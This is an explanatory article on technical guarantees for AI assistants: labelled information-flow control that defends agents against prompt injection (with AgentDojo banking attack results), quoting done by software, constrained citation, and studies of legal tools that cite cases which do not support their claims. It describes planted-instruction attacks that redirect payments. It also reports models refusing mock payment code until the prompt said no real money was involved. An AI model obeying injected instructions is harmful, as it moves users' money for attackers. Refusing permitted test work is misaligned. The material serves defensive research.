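Garby and colleagues first tried to handle this by comparing only the runs that finish, but found that definition to be wrong. Suppose a program picks A or B with equal probability, then loops forever if it picked B and a secret bit is 1. Half of the finished runs give A when the bit is 0, and all of them do when it is 1, although the secret affected only whether the program finished. The two cases are compatible under the paper's definition, because ω can give A and B a probability of one half each.

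The amount that leaks depends on how often runs fail to finish. If d₀ and d₁ are the probabilities that the two programs don't finish, then

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (d₀ + d₁).

The left side is the statistical distance between the two sets of results. If the programs fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, this distance is at most 3%. The bound follows from compatibility. For each result, ω is at least as large as both μ and ν, so the larger of the two values, summed over all results, is at most 1. The difference between two numbers is twice the larger one minus their sum. The differences between μ and ν therefore add up to at most 2 − 0.98 − 0.96 = 0.06, and the distance is half of this total, so it is at most 0.03.

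For example, the first program might give A in 60% of runs and B in 38%, while the second gives A in 56% and B in 40%. The distance averages the four-percentage-point fall in A and the two-point rise in B, so it is exactly 3%, even though the probability of A alone differs by four points.

If both programs always finish, the observer sees each result with the same probability under both. But if assertions halt half of the runs for one value of a secret and none for another, the bound is 25%, which is weak protection. The bound also covers only one run, and an observer who sees many runs can learn more. The theorem compares final results, so it doesn't cover what an observer might infer from how long a run takes.

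### What has to be trusted

Garby and colleagues also prove that the interpreter, the software that runs the assistant, produces results with exactly the probabilities that the theorem uses. This connects the theorem, which is about the rules of the language, to the software that must follow them. The proof holds whatever replies the model gives and however probable each one is, but it assumes that the model draws each reply independently, based only on the conversation it receives. A provider that carried information from one conversation into another would break this assumption.

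Secret text also leaves the tenant's computer when the program sends it to a hosted model. The theorem covers what the program outputs, while the attestation methods described earlier address whether the provider keeps a copy. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats the hosted model as untrusted, and its system can use a trusted local model for classified documents.

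The trusted base of LLMbda also includes the tools. In the formal model, a tool is a function inside the program, and the data it reads is part of the program too. Someone who connects LLMbda to a real bank has to make sure the bank's software behaves like this function. The tool's author also has to label its data correctly and put a check before every sensitive action.

### Endorsement

Enforcing labels strictly would block many ordinary requests. If the tenant asks her assistant to pay a bill, the account number has to come from the bill, which is untrusted, so the payment tool rejects it. LLMbda provides an explicit override, *endorse*, which relabels a value as trusted.

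Endorsement removes U but never S. Endorsing a password labelled {U, S} leaves it labelled {S}, so it stays secret. The resulting label must also contain every mark in the program-counter label. If a model writes code after reading an untrusted e-mail in the same conversation, that code runs with U in its program-counter label, so it can't remove U from any value.

The noninterference theorem holds for every observer only if the program contains no endorsements. Garby and colleagues prove that with endorsements, it still holds for an observer who can see all untrusted data, such as m = {U}. Secrets therefore stay protected however an attacker words the untrusted text and whatever the program endorses. But with endorsements, the theorem no longer guarantees that untrusted text can't affect trusted results, because the purpose of endorsement is to allow that.

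How much control an attacker gains depends on the endorsed value. Suppose a quarantined model sorts e-mails into four categories and the program endorses only the name of the chosen category. An e-mail's author can then influence at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of trusted data. An account number has no comparable limit, because a program can't list every account that the tenant might need to pay. Even one bit can matter if it decides whether a payment goes ahead.

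One endorsement can also lead to others. If a program endorses untrusted text and then prompts the model to write code based on it, the new code counts as trusted and its own endorsements take effect. Garby and colleagues describe a safeguard that marks each endorsed value and blocks further endorsement of that value or anything derived from it. They haven't proved exactly what this safeguard achieves.

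### The banking test

*AgentDojo* (2024) provides simulated environments for testing assistants against prompt injection. It combines ordinary user tasks with instructions that an attacker planted in the data. The banking environment has 16 user tasks and 9 attacks, which makes 144 pairs. One task, listed in *AutoDojo* (2026), a later study of such benchmarks, resembles the tenant's situation. The assistant has to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust the rent payment.

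Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on these tasks with three models. The model first writes a program and tests it on invented data, where payments have no effect and every file contains the same placeholder sentence. If the program fails, the model receives the error and tries again. With real data, an error message could bring untrusted text into the planning conversation. The model then writes a final program, which the interpreter runs on the simulated account. The model chooses which values to endorse while writing this final program, before any untrusted text can influence the choice.

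Each model attempted every task three times without attacks, and every pair of a task and an attack three times.

| Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Without attacks or endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 281 of 432 (65%) | not reported |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 (75%) | 274 of 432 (63%) | 30 of 48 (63%) |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 257 of 432 (59%) | 26 of 48 (54%) |

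Randori resisted all but two of the 1,296 attacks, but mostly not because of the labels. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never involve, such as a payment when the user had asked for a summary of transactions. Writing the program before reading any data generally defeats these attacks without labels. The other 47 pairs are a better test of the labels, because the program for the user's task could also have carried out the attack. Randori resisted the attack in 421 of the 423 runs on these pairs.

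This is a strong result, but the test was small. Even for the two models that resisted every attack on the 47 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the resistance rate is 92.4% to 100%. The attacks also came with the benchmark, so they weren't designed to exploit Randori's endorsements.

Both successful attacks were on GPT-5.2 and involved the same pair of user task and attack. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues consider this outside the scope of information-flow control because the task itself told the agent to act on the file, and the agent could have detected the substitution only by judging that the text looked suspicious. Without endorsement, the payment tool blocks the attack, but it would also block a genuine bill in the same file.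 Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers reported a similar case and also placed it outside their system's scope.

### The cost in usefulness

Removing endorsement lowered the share of completed tasks by 10 to 13 percentage points, largely because some tasks require the agent to act on the contents of a file. The effect of the labels themselves is harder to measure because the paper doesn't test Randori with its checks turned off. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL, it completed 67% to 71% of tasks without its checks and 37.5% with them. With both systems' checks on, Randori did much better than CaMeL, but it enforces less strict policies, so some of the advantage may come from allowing more. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are also wide, about 19 percentage points either way for Randori with GPT-5.2.

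The prompt also helped. It contained 14 rules about mistakes the designers had seen during development, some of them specific to the banking data. It included a statement that no real money was involved, because without that statement models often refused to write code that made payments or changed passwords. Results could be worse with unfamiliar tools or a real bank account.

Costa and colleagues argued that full noninterference would be too restrictive for an assistant, because it would effectively ban calling any tool that writes public data after calling one that may read secrets. Their system, FIDES, tracks direct copying but allows the choice and order of tool calls to reveal something about a secret. Randori's results suggest that full noninterference is practical for some tasks, with careful use of separate conversations.

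Another approach is to change what happens when a check fails. *APPA* (2026) criticises systems in which labels can only become more restrictive, because they leave the assistant unable to continue. Its design offers approved ways to recover. In the paper's tests, the system completed 64% to 91% of the work, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

### Choosing the labels

Someone also has to decide what each label should be. For the tenant, a simple choice is to label her whole inbox untrusted. A real addendum that the landlord e-mailed would then be untrusted, and her assistant couldn't adjust a payment based on it without an endorsement. If the mail tool instead labels the landlord's messages as trusted, anyone who gains access to his account can influence her payments. Costa and colleagues let a tool label individual fields of its results, so a date the mail server recorded could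 have a different label from the text of the message. This allows more tasks, but the tool's author has to make more labeling decisions and could get some of them wrong.

More detailed policies have the same drawback. According to *SPA* (2026), they can express constraints that simple labels can't, but the guarantee then depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. Odersky and colleagues' system, which checks an agent's code before it runs, also needs permissions tailored to each agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that enforcing a policy doesn't establish that it captures what the user wanted, and that establishing this remains an open research problem.

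### A trusted label on a false answer

A label records where a value came from. Suppose the tenant uploads her signed lease, labels it trusted, and asks the assistant to draft a notice to her landlord. A model reads the file in a clean conversation and summarises it as "60 days' notice". Only trusted text has influenced this summary, so its label is {}. The mail tool's assertion passes, so the tool sends the notice. If the addendum was on the last page of the same file and the model overlooked it, the summary is wrong, but every label is correct and the theorem still holds.

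Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted, for instance by misinterpreting what the user wants. Labels can also block a correct answer. If the addendum had arrived by e-mail and a model had read it correctly, "30 days" would have the label {U}, and the mail tool would not put it in the notice.

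## Quotations copied by software

A model that summarises a lease can introduce a mistake that no label reveals. Showing the tenant the clause itself avoids part of this problem. But a language model generates a quotation one token at a time, like any other text, so it can change a word or a digit even when the original is in its prompt. In 2024, Matt Yeung of the medical-device design company Invetech described a method called Deterministic Quoting, in which the model only chooses which passage to quote and ordinary software copies the text. Yeung designed it for healthcare, where a misquoted guideline could harm a patient.

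### From reference to quotation

Deterministic Quoting adds a few steps to retrieval-augmented generation.

1. The software splits the documents into passages of about a paragraph, following the documents' own divisions where possible.
2. It gives each passage a unique reference, such as "Lease, clause 12", and stores both in a database.
3. When a user asks a question, a search selects some passages, and the software puts them in the prompt with their references.
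4. The model writes an answer and marks each quotation with tags and a reference.
5. The software discards the model's version of the quoted text and keeps only the reference.
6. The software looks up the reference. If it exists, the software inserts the stored passage. If not, the model has invented the reference, and the software treats the quotation as invalid.
7. The interface shows the inserted passage in a blue box with a link to the source, and the model's own words on a white background.

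Let D(r) be the text that the database stores under reference r. Every blue box is guaranteed to show D(r), character for character, for some r in the database. Step 5 ensures this for any model, however unreliable, because nothing the model writes as a quotation reaches the box.

The trusted base consists of the database, the lookup program and the interface. The interface must also stop the model's prose from imitating a blue box, for example with formatting commands. The guarantee doesn't cover words that the model puts in ordinary quotation marks on the white background.

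References have to be unique, which Yeung notes can be difficult when a collection contains duplicates or several revisions of one document. If the tenant's folder holds an early draft and the signed lease, and both contain a "Lease, clause 12", the software could display the draft's clause.

Yeung compared the method with a standard system in a preliminary test with a sample of 60. No blue box contained altered text. The rate of invented details outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%, the share of relevant quotations rose from 90% to 92%, and the share of questions answered rose from 83% to 88%. The last two gains amount to only about one and three answers, and the data isn't public, so the test mainly suggests that the method doesn't make answers much worse.

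### Searching for the quotation afterwards

A simpler method lets the model write the quotation and then searches for it in the source. The program usually replaces runs of spaces and line breaks with single spaces, then checks whether the quotation appears unbroken in the source. A quotation that passes is as exact as one in a blue box, apart from spacing. If the model misquotes, however, this check can only reject the quotation, whereas Deterministic Quoting displays the correct text.

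*Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested such a check on 200 abstracts of cancer trials. Three models had to decide whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease or both, and support the decision with a quotation. Depending on the model, 83.3% to 91.2% of runs contained an exact quotation. The models declined to answer in some of the other runs, so misquotation was probably rarer than these figures suggest. A separate model then judged whether the quotations supported the decisions, and found that they did for only 48.0% to 78.8% of the answers that came with evidence. That judge can also make mistakes, but the gap is large enough to show that the models were much better at copying a real sentence than at choosing one that supported their answer.

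Some programs also accept near matches. *The Deterministic Layer Under the LLM*, by the software company Vaquill, describes a check that passes a quotation if it matches the source exactly or overlaps with it heavily, and that ignores short fragments. A loose threshold can miss serious errors. Changing "60 days" to "30 days" alters one character, so 99.5% of a 200-character clause would still match. When a quotation fails the check, Vaquill's program removes the quotation formatting and shows the text as ordinary prose. Readers no longer take it for an exact quotation, but they still see the incorrect wording.

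A short string can also match in the wrong place. "60 days" might appear in clause 12 and again in a clause about repairs. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this kind of matching goes wrong in summaries of basketball games. In SymGen, the paper's system, a model writes the name of a field in a table of statistics, and a program inserts the value, much as Deterministic Quoting inserts a passage. Human annotators judged 99.5% to 99.8% of these references correct. When a program instead linked each value in the finished text to a field with the same value, only 35% to 46% of the links were correct. Many fields in a basketball table hold the same number, so a match alone doesn't show which field the sentence is about.

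### Restricting the next token

*Constrained decoding* prevents an invalid citation while the model is writing. A grammar specifies which tokens may come next. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in A, if t is in A, and 0 otherwise.

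Suppose a search returned two documents and the model is about to write the document number in a citation. It assigns a probability of 10% to "1", 30% to "2" and 60% to "7". Document 7 doesn't exist, so the software removes that option and rescales the others to 25% and 75%, which ensures that the citation names a real document.

The open-source program citeformer applies this method to models that run on the user's own hardware. The developers' *Guarantees* page reports a test in which the prompt demanded citations to documents 7 and 8 when only six existed. The model always cited the nonexistent documents unless citeformer constrained its output, which made those citations impossible. For hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, citeformer relies on the provider to reject any response that doesn't fit a required format. The user has to trust the provider's check, because nobody outside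 the company can see how the model selected its tokens.

Forcing a valid citation can hide a problem. An invalid citation to document 7 is a visible error, and Deterministic Quoting would reject it. Constrained decoding makes the model cite document 1 or 2 instead, which looks normal even if neither supports the claim. The developers acknowledge that when a search returns only irrelevant passages, the model may have to cite them anyway. They offer a separate check in which another model judges whether the passage entails the claim, but this doesn't prove that it does.

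Their strictest setting requires a citation for every sentence and, by default, limits sentences to 240 characters to keep small models from getting stuck. The program cuts off longer sentences, sometimes mid-clause, and puts the citation there, so a sentence could lose an exception at its end.

### Citation features from model providers

Developers can also get citations directly from a model provider. Anthropic's documentation, *Citations*, explains how this works for Claude models. The software divides the supplied documents into sentences, and the model writes its citations in a standard format. The software then converts each citation into the cited text and its location, which is a range of characters in plain text, pages in a PDF, or blocks if the developer divided the text. In May 2026, Anthropic described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the supplied documents.

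This commercial feature is close to Yeung's Deterministic Quoting. The programmer Simon Willison describes it as handling the difficult parts of that method for the developer, who must still build the search that finds relevant documents. The main difference is that a hospital that builds Yeung's system can inspect the lookup program, while a customer of the commercial feature has to trust software on the provider's servers.

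The guarantee covers the citations that appear, but some claims may have none. When developers use the feature to extract particular facts from a document, Anthropic advises them to check that each fact has a value and a citation, because the service guarantees neither. The feature also can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text. If the tenant's lease is an ordinary PDF but the addendum is a scan without extractable text, the assistant could cite clause 12 but not the addendum that changed it.

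### Training a model to quote more often

*Quote-Tuning* uses no lookup when it answers. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to reproduce more text from Wikipedia, which models have usually seen during their original training. They measured quotation with a score called QUIP:

QUIP(x) = (25-character fragments of x that occur in Wikipedia) / (all 25-character fragments of x).

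The fragments overlap, so a 100-character answer contains 76 of them. For each question, the model wrote several answers and a program scored them. The researchers paired a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length and trained the model to prefer the first. Scoring was fast because it used a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a stored fragment but occasionally reports one that isn't there.

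The training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions that people had typed into Google. The base version's score for continuing Wikipedia passages rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of the chat model's answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%.

These averages guarantee nothing about a single answer. A false statement can still score high, because each fragment is matched separately. Wikipedia contains the sentence "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar won the award a record six times", about basketball's most valuable player award. Michael Jordan won it five times, but if a model wrote "Michael Jordan won the award a record six times", at least 9 of the 23 fragments would still match, a score of at least 39%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score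 doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones, and they leave identifying each quotation's source to future work. The method also couldn't help the tenant much, because her lease was never in the training data.

### An exact quotation in a wrong answer

Suppose the tenant's assistant uses Deterministic Quoting. The model writes "You must give 60 days' notice" and the reference for clause 12. The blue box shows the clause exactly as it appears in the file, but the answer is still wrong because it leaves out the addendum.

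The quotation lacks context, and the blue box looks the same whether the search missed the addendum or the model received it and did not quote it. Shorter quotations leave out more, but no general rule determines how much context a reader needs. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions only with exact extracts from papers on computational linguistics. To create a test set, the researchers marked the relevant text themselves. They kept one 92-character sentence from a 4,700-character description of an algorithm, and 76% of the text in another paper's introduction.

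The model can also choose the wrong passage, such as a clause about how much notice the landlord must give. Recski and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of a query and a passage, 47 of which they considered relevant. Of the words their best model selected, 65% were among those the researchers had marked, and it found only 45% of the marked words. A general-purpose model prompted to select broadly extracted text from 65 passages, so at least 18 of those were irrelevant. Every extract in the test was an exact quotation, including those from irrelevant passages. The test was small, and the researchers didn't measure how far they agreed with each other.

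Commentary can make an accurate quotation misleading. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, had a model write a template for each answer about a patient's records, and software filled it with exact sentences from those records. In one example, the model's opening words introduce a list of reasons for an emergency operation, but the last item is a sentence about the wound healing well, which can't have been a reason to operate. Kovács and colleagues warn that the model's framing can introduce such errors. To keep answers under 75 words, they also had a model rewrite the longer ones, which were then no longer fully verbatim.

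The stored text may contain errors, usually because a program extracted it from a PDF or a scan. When Recski and colleagues converted more than 114,000 papers to text, the program replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders. If a program misread the number in clause 12 as "80", the software would still copy "80 days" into the blue box. A reader who followed a link to the original page could catch the error.

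Finally, the source can be false. A landlord could upload a forged lease, or a hospital could leave a withdrawn guideline in its database. Citeformer's developers acknowledge that bad sources lead to bad output, even when the output is cited.

### Whether the guarantee is trivial

This guarantee is easy to prove, because any program can copy text from a database without changing it, but it rules out serious errors. A model can invent a quotation, drop the word "not", change a dose, or attribute real words to the wrong document. None of these errors can happen in a blue box as long as the trusted base works, because the software takes the text and its reference from the same database entry. The lookup program is also short enough to read in full, which helps a hospital that has to audit the system.

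The guarantee also reduces how much a reader has to check. Suppose a model misquotes one passage in a hundred. The reader doesn't know which one, so she has to compare all hundred with their sources. If software copied every passage, she can skip these comparisons. She still has to read each passage and decide whether it supports the claim, and in legal research tools it often doesn't. In the lease example, the tenant needn't open the file to confirm the wording of clause 12, but she does have to check whether a later amendment changed it.

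The saving in practice may be modest. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to decide whether summaries of basketball games contained an error. Each planted error replaced one reference with another whose value was close, so the program inserted a real number from the wrong field. For half of the summaries, participants could point at a number and see which field it came from. With this help, they decided about 20% faster and felt 5% more confident, but their answers were no more accurate.

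The blue box could have a similar effect if readers extend their trust in the quotation to the sentence beside it. Yeung says users intuitively grasp the difference between the two backgrounds, but he gives no measurements.

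## Legal research tools and citations that do not support the claim

Even when a quotation is accurate, the reader still has to decide whether it supports the claim beside it. *Citation support* means that the cited passage entails the claim. It matters a great deal in American law, where courts settle many questions by following earlier cases. A lawyer who cites a case is usually relying on its *holding*, which is the court's decision on a legal question. From 2023, companies sold lawyers research tools with promises about citations, and Stanford researchers then measured how often the tools were wrong.

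### What the companies promised

When LexisNexis (2023) put Lexis+ AI on general sale in the United States on 25 October 2023, its press release advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". A hallucination is false or invented content from a model. Read literally, the phrase is a process guarantee that every link leads to a real legal document. It doesn't cover whether the document supports the answer, or whether the answer is right. But it is easy to read more into it. For example, the web address of a report on the launch by the legal technology site LawNext (2023) contains the words "hallucination free answers to legal questions", which applies the claim to answers as well as citations.

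*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) collected other companies' claims about the answers themselves. In 2023, Casetext said that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and bought Casetext, said in the same year that its checks "ensure our answers are grounded in good law". In February 2024, one of its executives said that retrieval-augmented generation "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". According to Magesh and colleagues, none of these companies had published evidence for its claims. The companies also disagreed on what a hallucination was. Even within Thomson Reuters, one executive seemed to mean only invented cases and laws, while another meant any plausible response that was completely false.

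### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool search cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides written by Thomson Reuters lawyers. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, the same questions without giving it any documents.

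The researchers registered their 202 questions in March 2024, before the test, to show that they hadn't picked questions because the tools got them wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from practice bar exams. Seventy had answers that depended on a place or a date, such as whether a later court had overruled a case. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

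Coders with legal expertise scored every answer by hand. They called an answer correct if it was accurate and relevant, and incorrect if it contained any factual error. For correct answers, they also checked the sources. Suppose a tool says that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer is *grounded* if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established this right. It is *misgrounded* if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and *ungrounded* if it cites nothing. The source also had to be the governing law for the question, so an answer that accurately described a case from the wrong jurisdiction counted as misgrounded.

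The coders then labeled the answers accurate if they were correct and grounded, incomplete if they were ungrounded or refusals, and hallucinated if they were incorrect or misgrounded.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 |

The last column includes both false answers and true answers that cite the wrong source, so it isn't a rate of unsupported citations. Ask Practical Law AI also looks about as reliable as Lexis+ AI in that column because it so often gave no usable answer. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them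 more chances to contain an error.

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval helped. But the results contradict claims that retrieval had nearly eliminated hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and they don't present their figures as the error rate in everyday legal work.

LexisNexis came closer to keeping its narrower promise, because its links did lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could satisfy this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. They also mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025, which would break even the narrow promise.

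Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, then granted access after the researchers released their first results. LexisNexis launched a second version of its tool after the test, stating that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". By May 2025, LexisNexis (2025) was advertising ways the tool "reduces" the risk of hallucination and describing its citations as "real, verifiable, and linked to primary legal sources".

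### A real case with the opposite holding

One of Westlaw's errors concerned *Robers v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court case about how much a man who had obtained mortgages by fraud owed the banks. The law reduces such a debt by the value of any part of the property that the victim gets back. Westlaw's tool said *Robers* established that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as a return of "any part" of the loan money. Magesh and colleagues point out that the Court held the opposite. The property is the money the banks lost, so receiving the collateral doesn't count as getting part of it back.

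This error would pass most automatic checks.

1. A database lookup of the citation, 572 U.S. 639, finds a real case.
2. The name of the case matches the citation.
3. A check for overruled cases finds nothing wrong, because the error is in the description of the case.
4. A text search finds the quoted words "any part" in the opinion.
5. A similarity score would probably be high, because the answer and the opinion both discuss lenders, collateral and returned property.

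To catch the error, a person or program has to work out what the Court held and compare it with the answer. Software that copies quotations exactly would help a reader who reads the quoted passage, but it wouldn't correct the sentence beside the quotation.

Magesh and colleagues list nine other Westlaw errors, and in three of them the tool also reversed a holding. In another, it generated the false claim that a court had recognised users' intellectual property in an online game. The court had only described an announcement by the defendant company, so even an exact quotation from the opinion could have seemed to support the claim.

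Automatic checks can also make an error harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the sentence first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the check removed a citation that could have helped the reader find the error.

Better search wouldn't have prevented all of these errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers contained reasoning errors, often based on documents that looked relevant.

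### Legal tools since 2024

The Stanford figures describe products from early 2024, and there is little later evidence about such tools. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when lawyers can reasonably rely on AI, describes the published evaluations as snapshots of particular tools on different tasks and notes that they appear slowly while the field changes fast.

*VLAIR* (2025) is one of the larger recent tests. In July 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing which product had written them. The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the four products got 74% to 78%, and a group of lawyers working without generative AI got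 69%.

The specialist tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on sources. That score reflects how relevant and valid the cited sources were, but Vals AI doesn't report how many citations failed to support their claims. The test left out LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Companies volunteered to take part and could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a Vals AI customer. The results suggest that good legal answers have become common, but they don't show whether the tools Stanford tested have improved.

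### Invented cases

An invented case is the easier error to catch. An American case citation gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page, so a program can look it up and compare the name. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348. There is a case at that page, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

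Liu and colleagues used this kind of check to measure how often ChatGPT invents cases. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had been ChatGPT's free default between late 2023 and late 2025. The share of citations with no matching case fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a document with 20 citations would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one invented case at the 1.23% rate, and a 74% chance at the 6.57% rate. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures, but newer models put more citations in each document.

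A lookup can miss a correct citation if the database is incomplete. Liu and colleagues' test set included 132 correct citations that had no match in CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model tested as a citation checker, wrongly flagged 65.9% of them. GPT-5 more often checked other sources before deciding, and flagged 25.0%. Paid databases have fewer gaps, but people who represent themselves in court often can't afford them.

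### Measuring whether a case supports a claim

Human coding is the usual standard for citation support, and it has errors of its own. In the Stanford study, a fourth coder independently scored 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The study's kappa was 0.77, which is good for a task of this kind, but the coders still disagreed about roughly one answer in seven. Small differences between tools therefore mean little, though the gap between 17% and 33% is too large to dismiss.

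Hand coding is slow, so researchers and companies also use *entailment models*, which classify a passage as supporting a claim, contradicting it or doing neither. A general-purpose language model can do the same job if prompted for a yes or no.

Legal citations are hard to classify. A court opinion can run to many pages, so the checker first has to find the relevant part. Lawyers also argue by analogy, which isn't strict entailment. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an evaluation must consider the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the proceedings and the status of the source, as well as the text. Even a perfect entailment model that checks only the text could approve a passage from a case that a higher court has since overruled.

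*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested how well general-purpose models judge whether a citation supports a claim. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them. The easy version replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, while the hard version kept the case but changed the page number. The model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text at the cited location, and had to decide whether that text supported the claim.

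The models detected 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases but did much worse on wrong pages, as these four of the 14 model configurations show.

| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Valid citations flagged, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | Valid citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
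| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

Suppose a firm checks 1,000 citations to court opinions, of which 50 point to the wrong page. At the rates for GPT-5.4, the model would catch about 30 of the 50, miss the other 20, and flag about 124 valid citations. Only about one warning in five would be correct.

The models tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. When GPT-5 missed an error, it often wrote that the page "expressly states" something that wasn't there. Most of the hard examples contained a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words appeared nowhere on the page. A text search would have caught these. A stricter prompt that told the models to check for the quoted words and for specific support made them catch more errors but also reject more valid citations.

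The test has limits. Three legal analysts checked a sample and agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the "errors" the models missed may have been valid citations. A wrong page number is often less serious than a reversed holding, because the case may support the claim on another page. All four models in the table have successors that may do better.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models could detect misdescribed cases by planting five kinds of error in excerpts from briefs and giving the models tools to search legal databases. GPT-5 found 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings and 95.2% of the altered quotations, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model, was right in 76.1% of its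 warnings but found only 62.8% of the errors. These systems could help a lawyer decide what to read first, but they are not reliable enough to replace the lawyer's own reading.

Models showed a similar gap in the cancer-trial test by Windisch and colleagues. They were much better at copying a real sentence than at choosing one that supported their decision. If the model that judged support also tended to accept sentences just for being on the right topic, the gap was wider than the test showed.

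### When no case supports the claim

Sometimes the right response is that no available case supports the claim. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models would say so. In each of 5,314 questions, the model saw a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and was asked which of five holdings belonged there. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made a sixth option, "none of these", the right answer.

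Six generative models chose a wrong holding on 38% to 86% of these questions. They were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the most capable models may do better. Demir also tested four *decision models*, which give a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, TypeSafe's Jev, chose a wrong holding 30.1% of the time, compared with 37.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the generative models.

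Jev wrongly answered "none of these" for 26.2% of the questions that had a correct holding, while every generative model did so for less than 8%. Compared with Gemini, Jev avoided about 129 wrong citations but left at least 660 more answerable questions unanswered. That is about five extra lookups for each wrong citation avoided, which a lawyer facing a fine might well accept. Demir also tried accepting an answer only when a decision model and Gemini agreed, which halved Gemini's wrong citations.

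### What courts have done

The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, made invented citations famous, but it also involved misrepresented ones. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that relied on ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in the filing.

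The database had 149 entries in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. Demir, writing the same month, counted 2,203. In 933 of those (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support.

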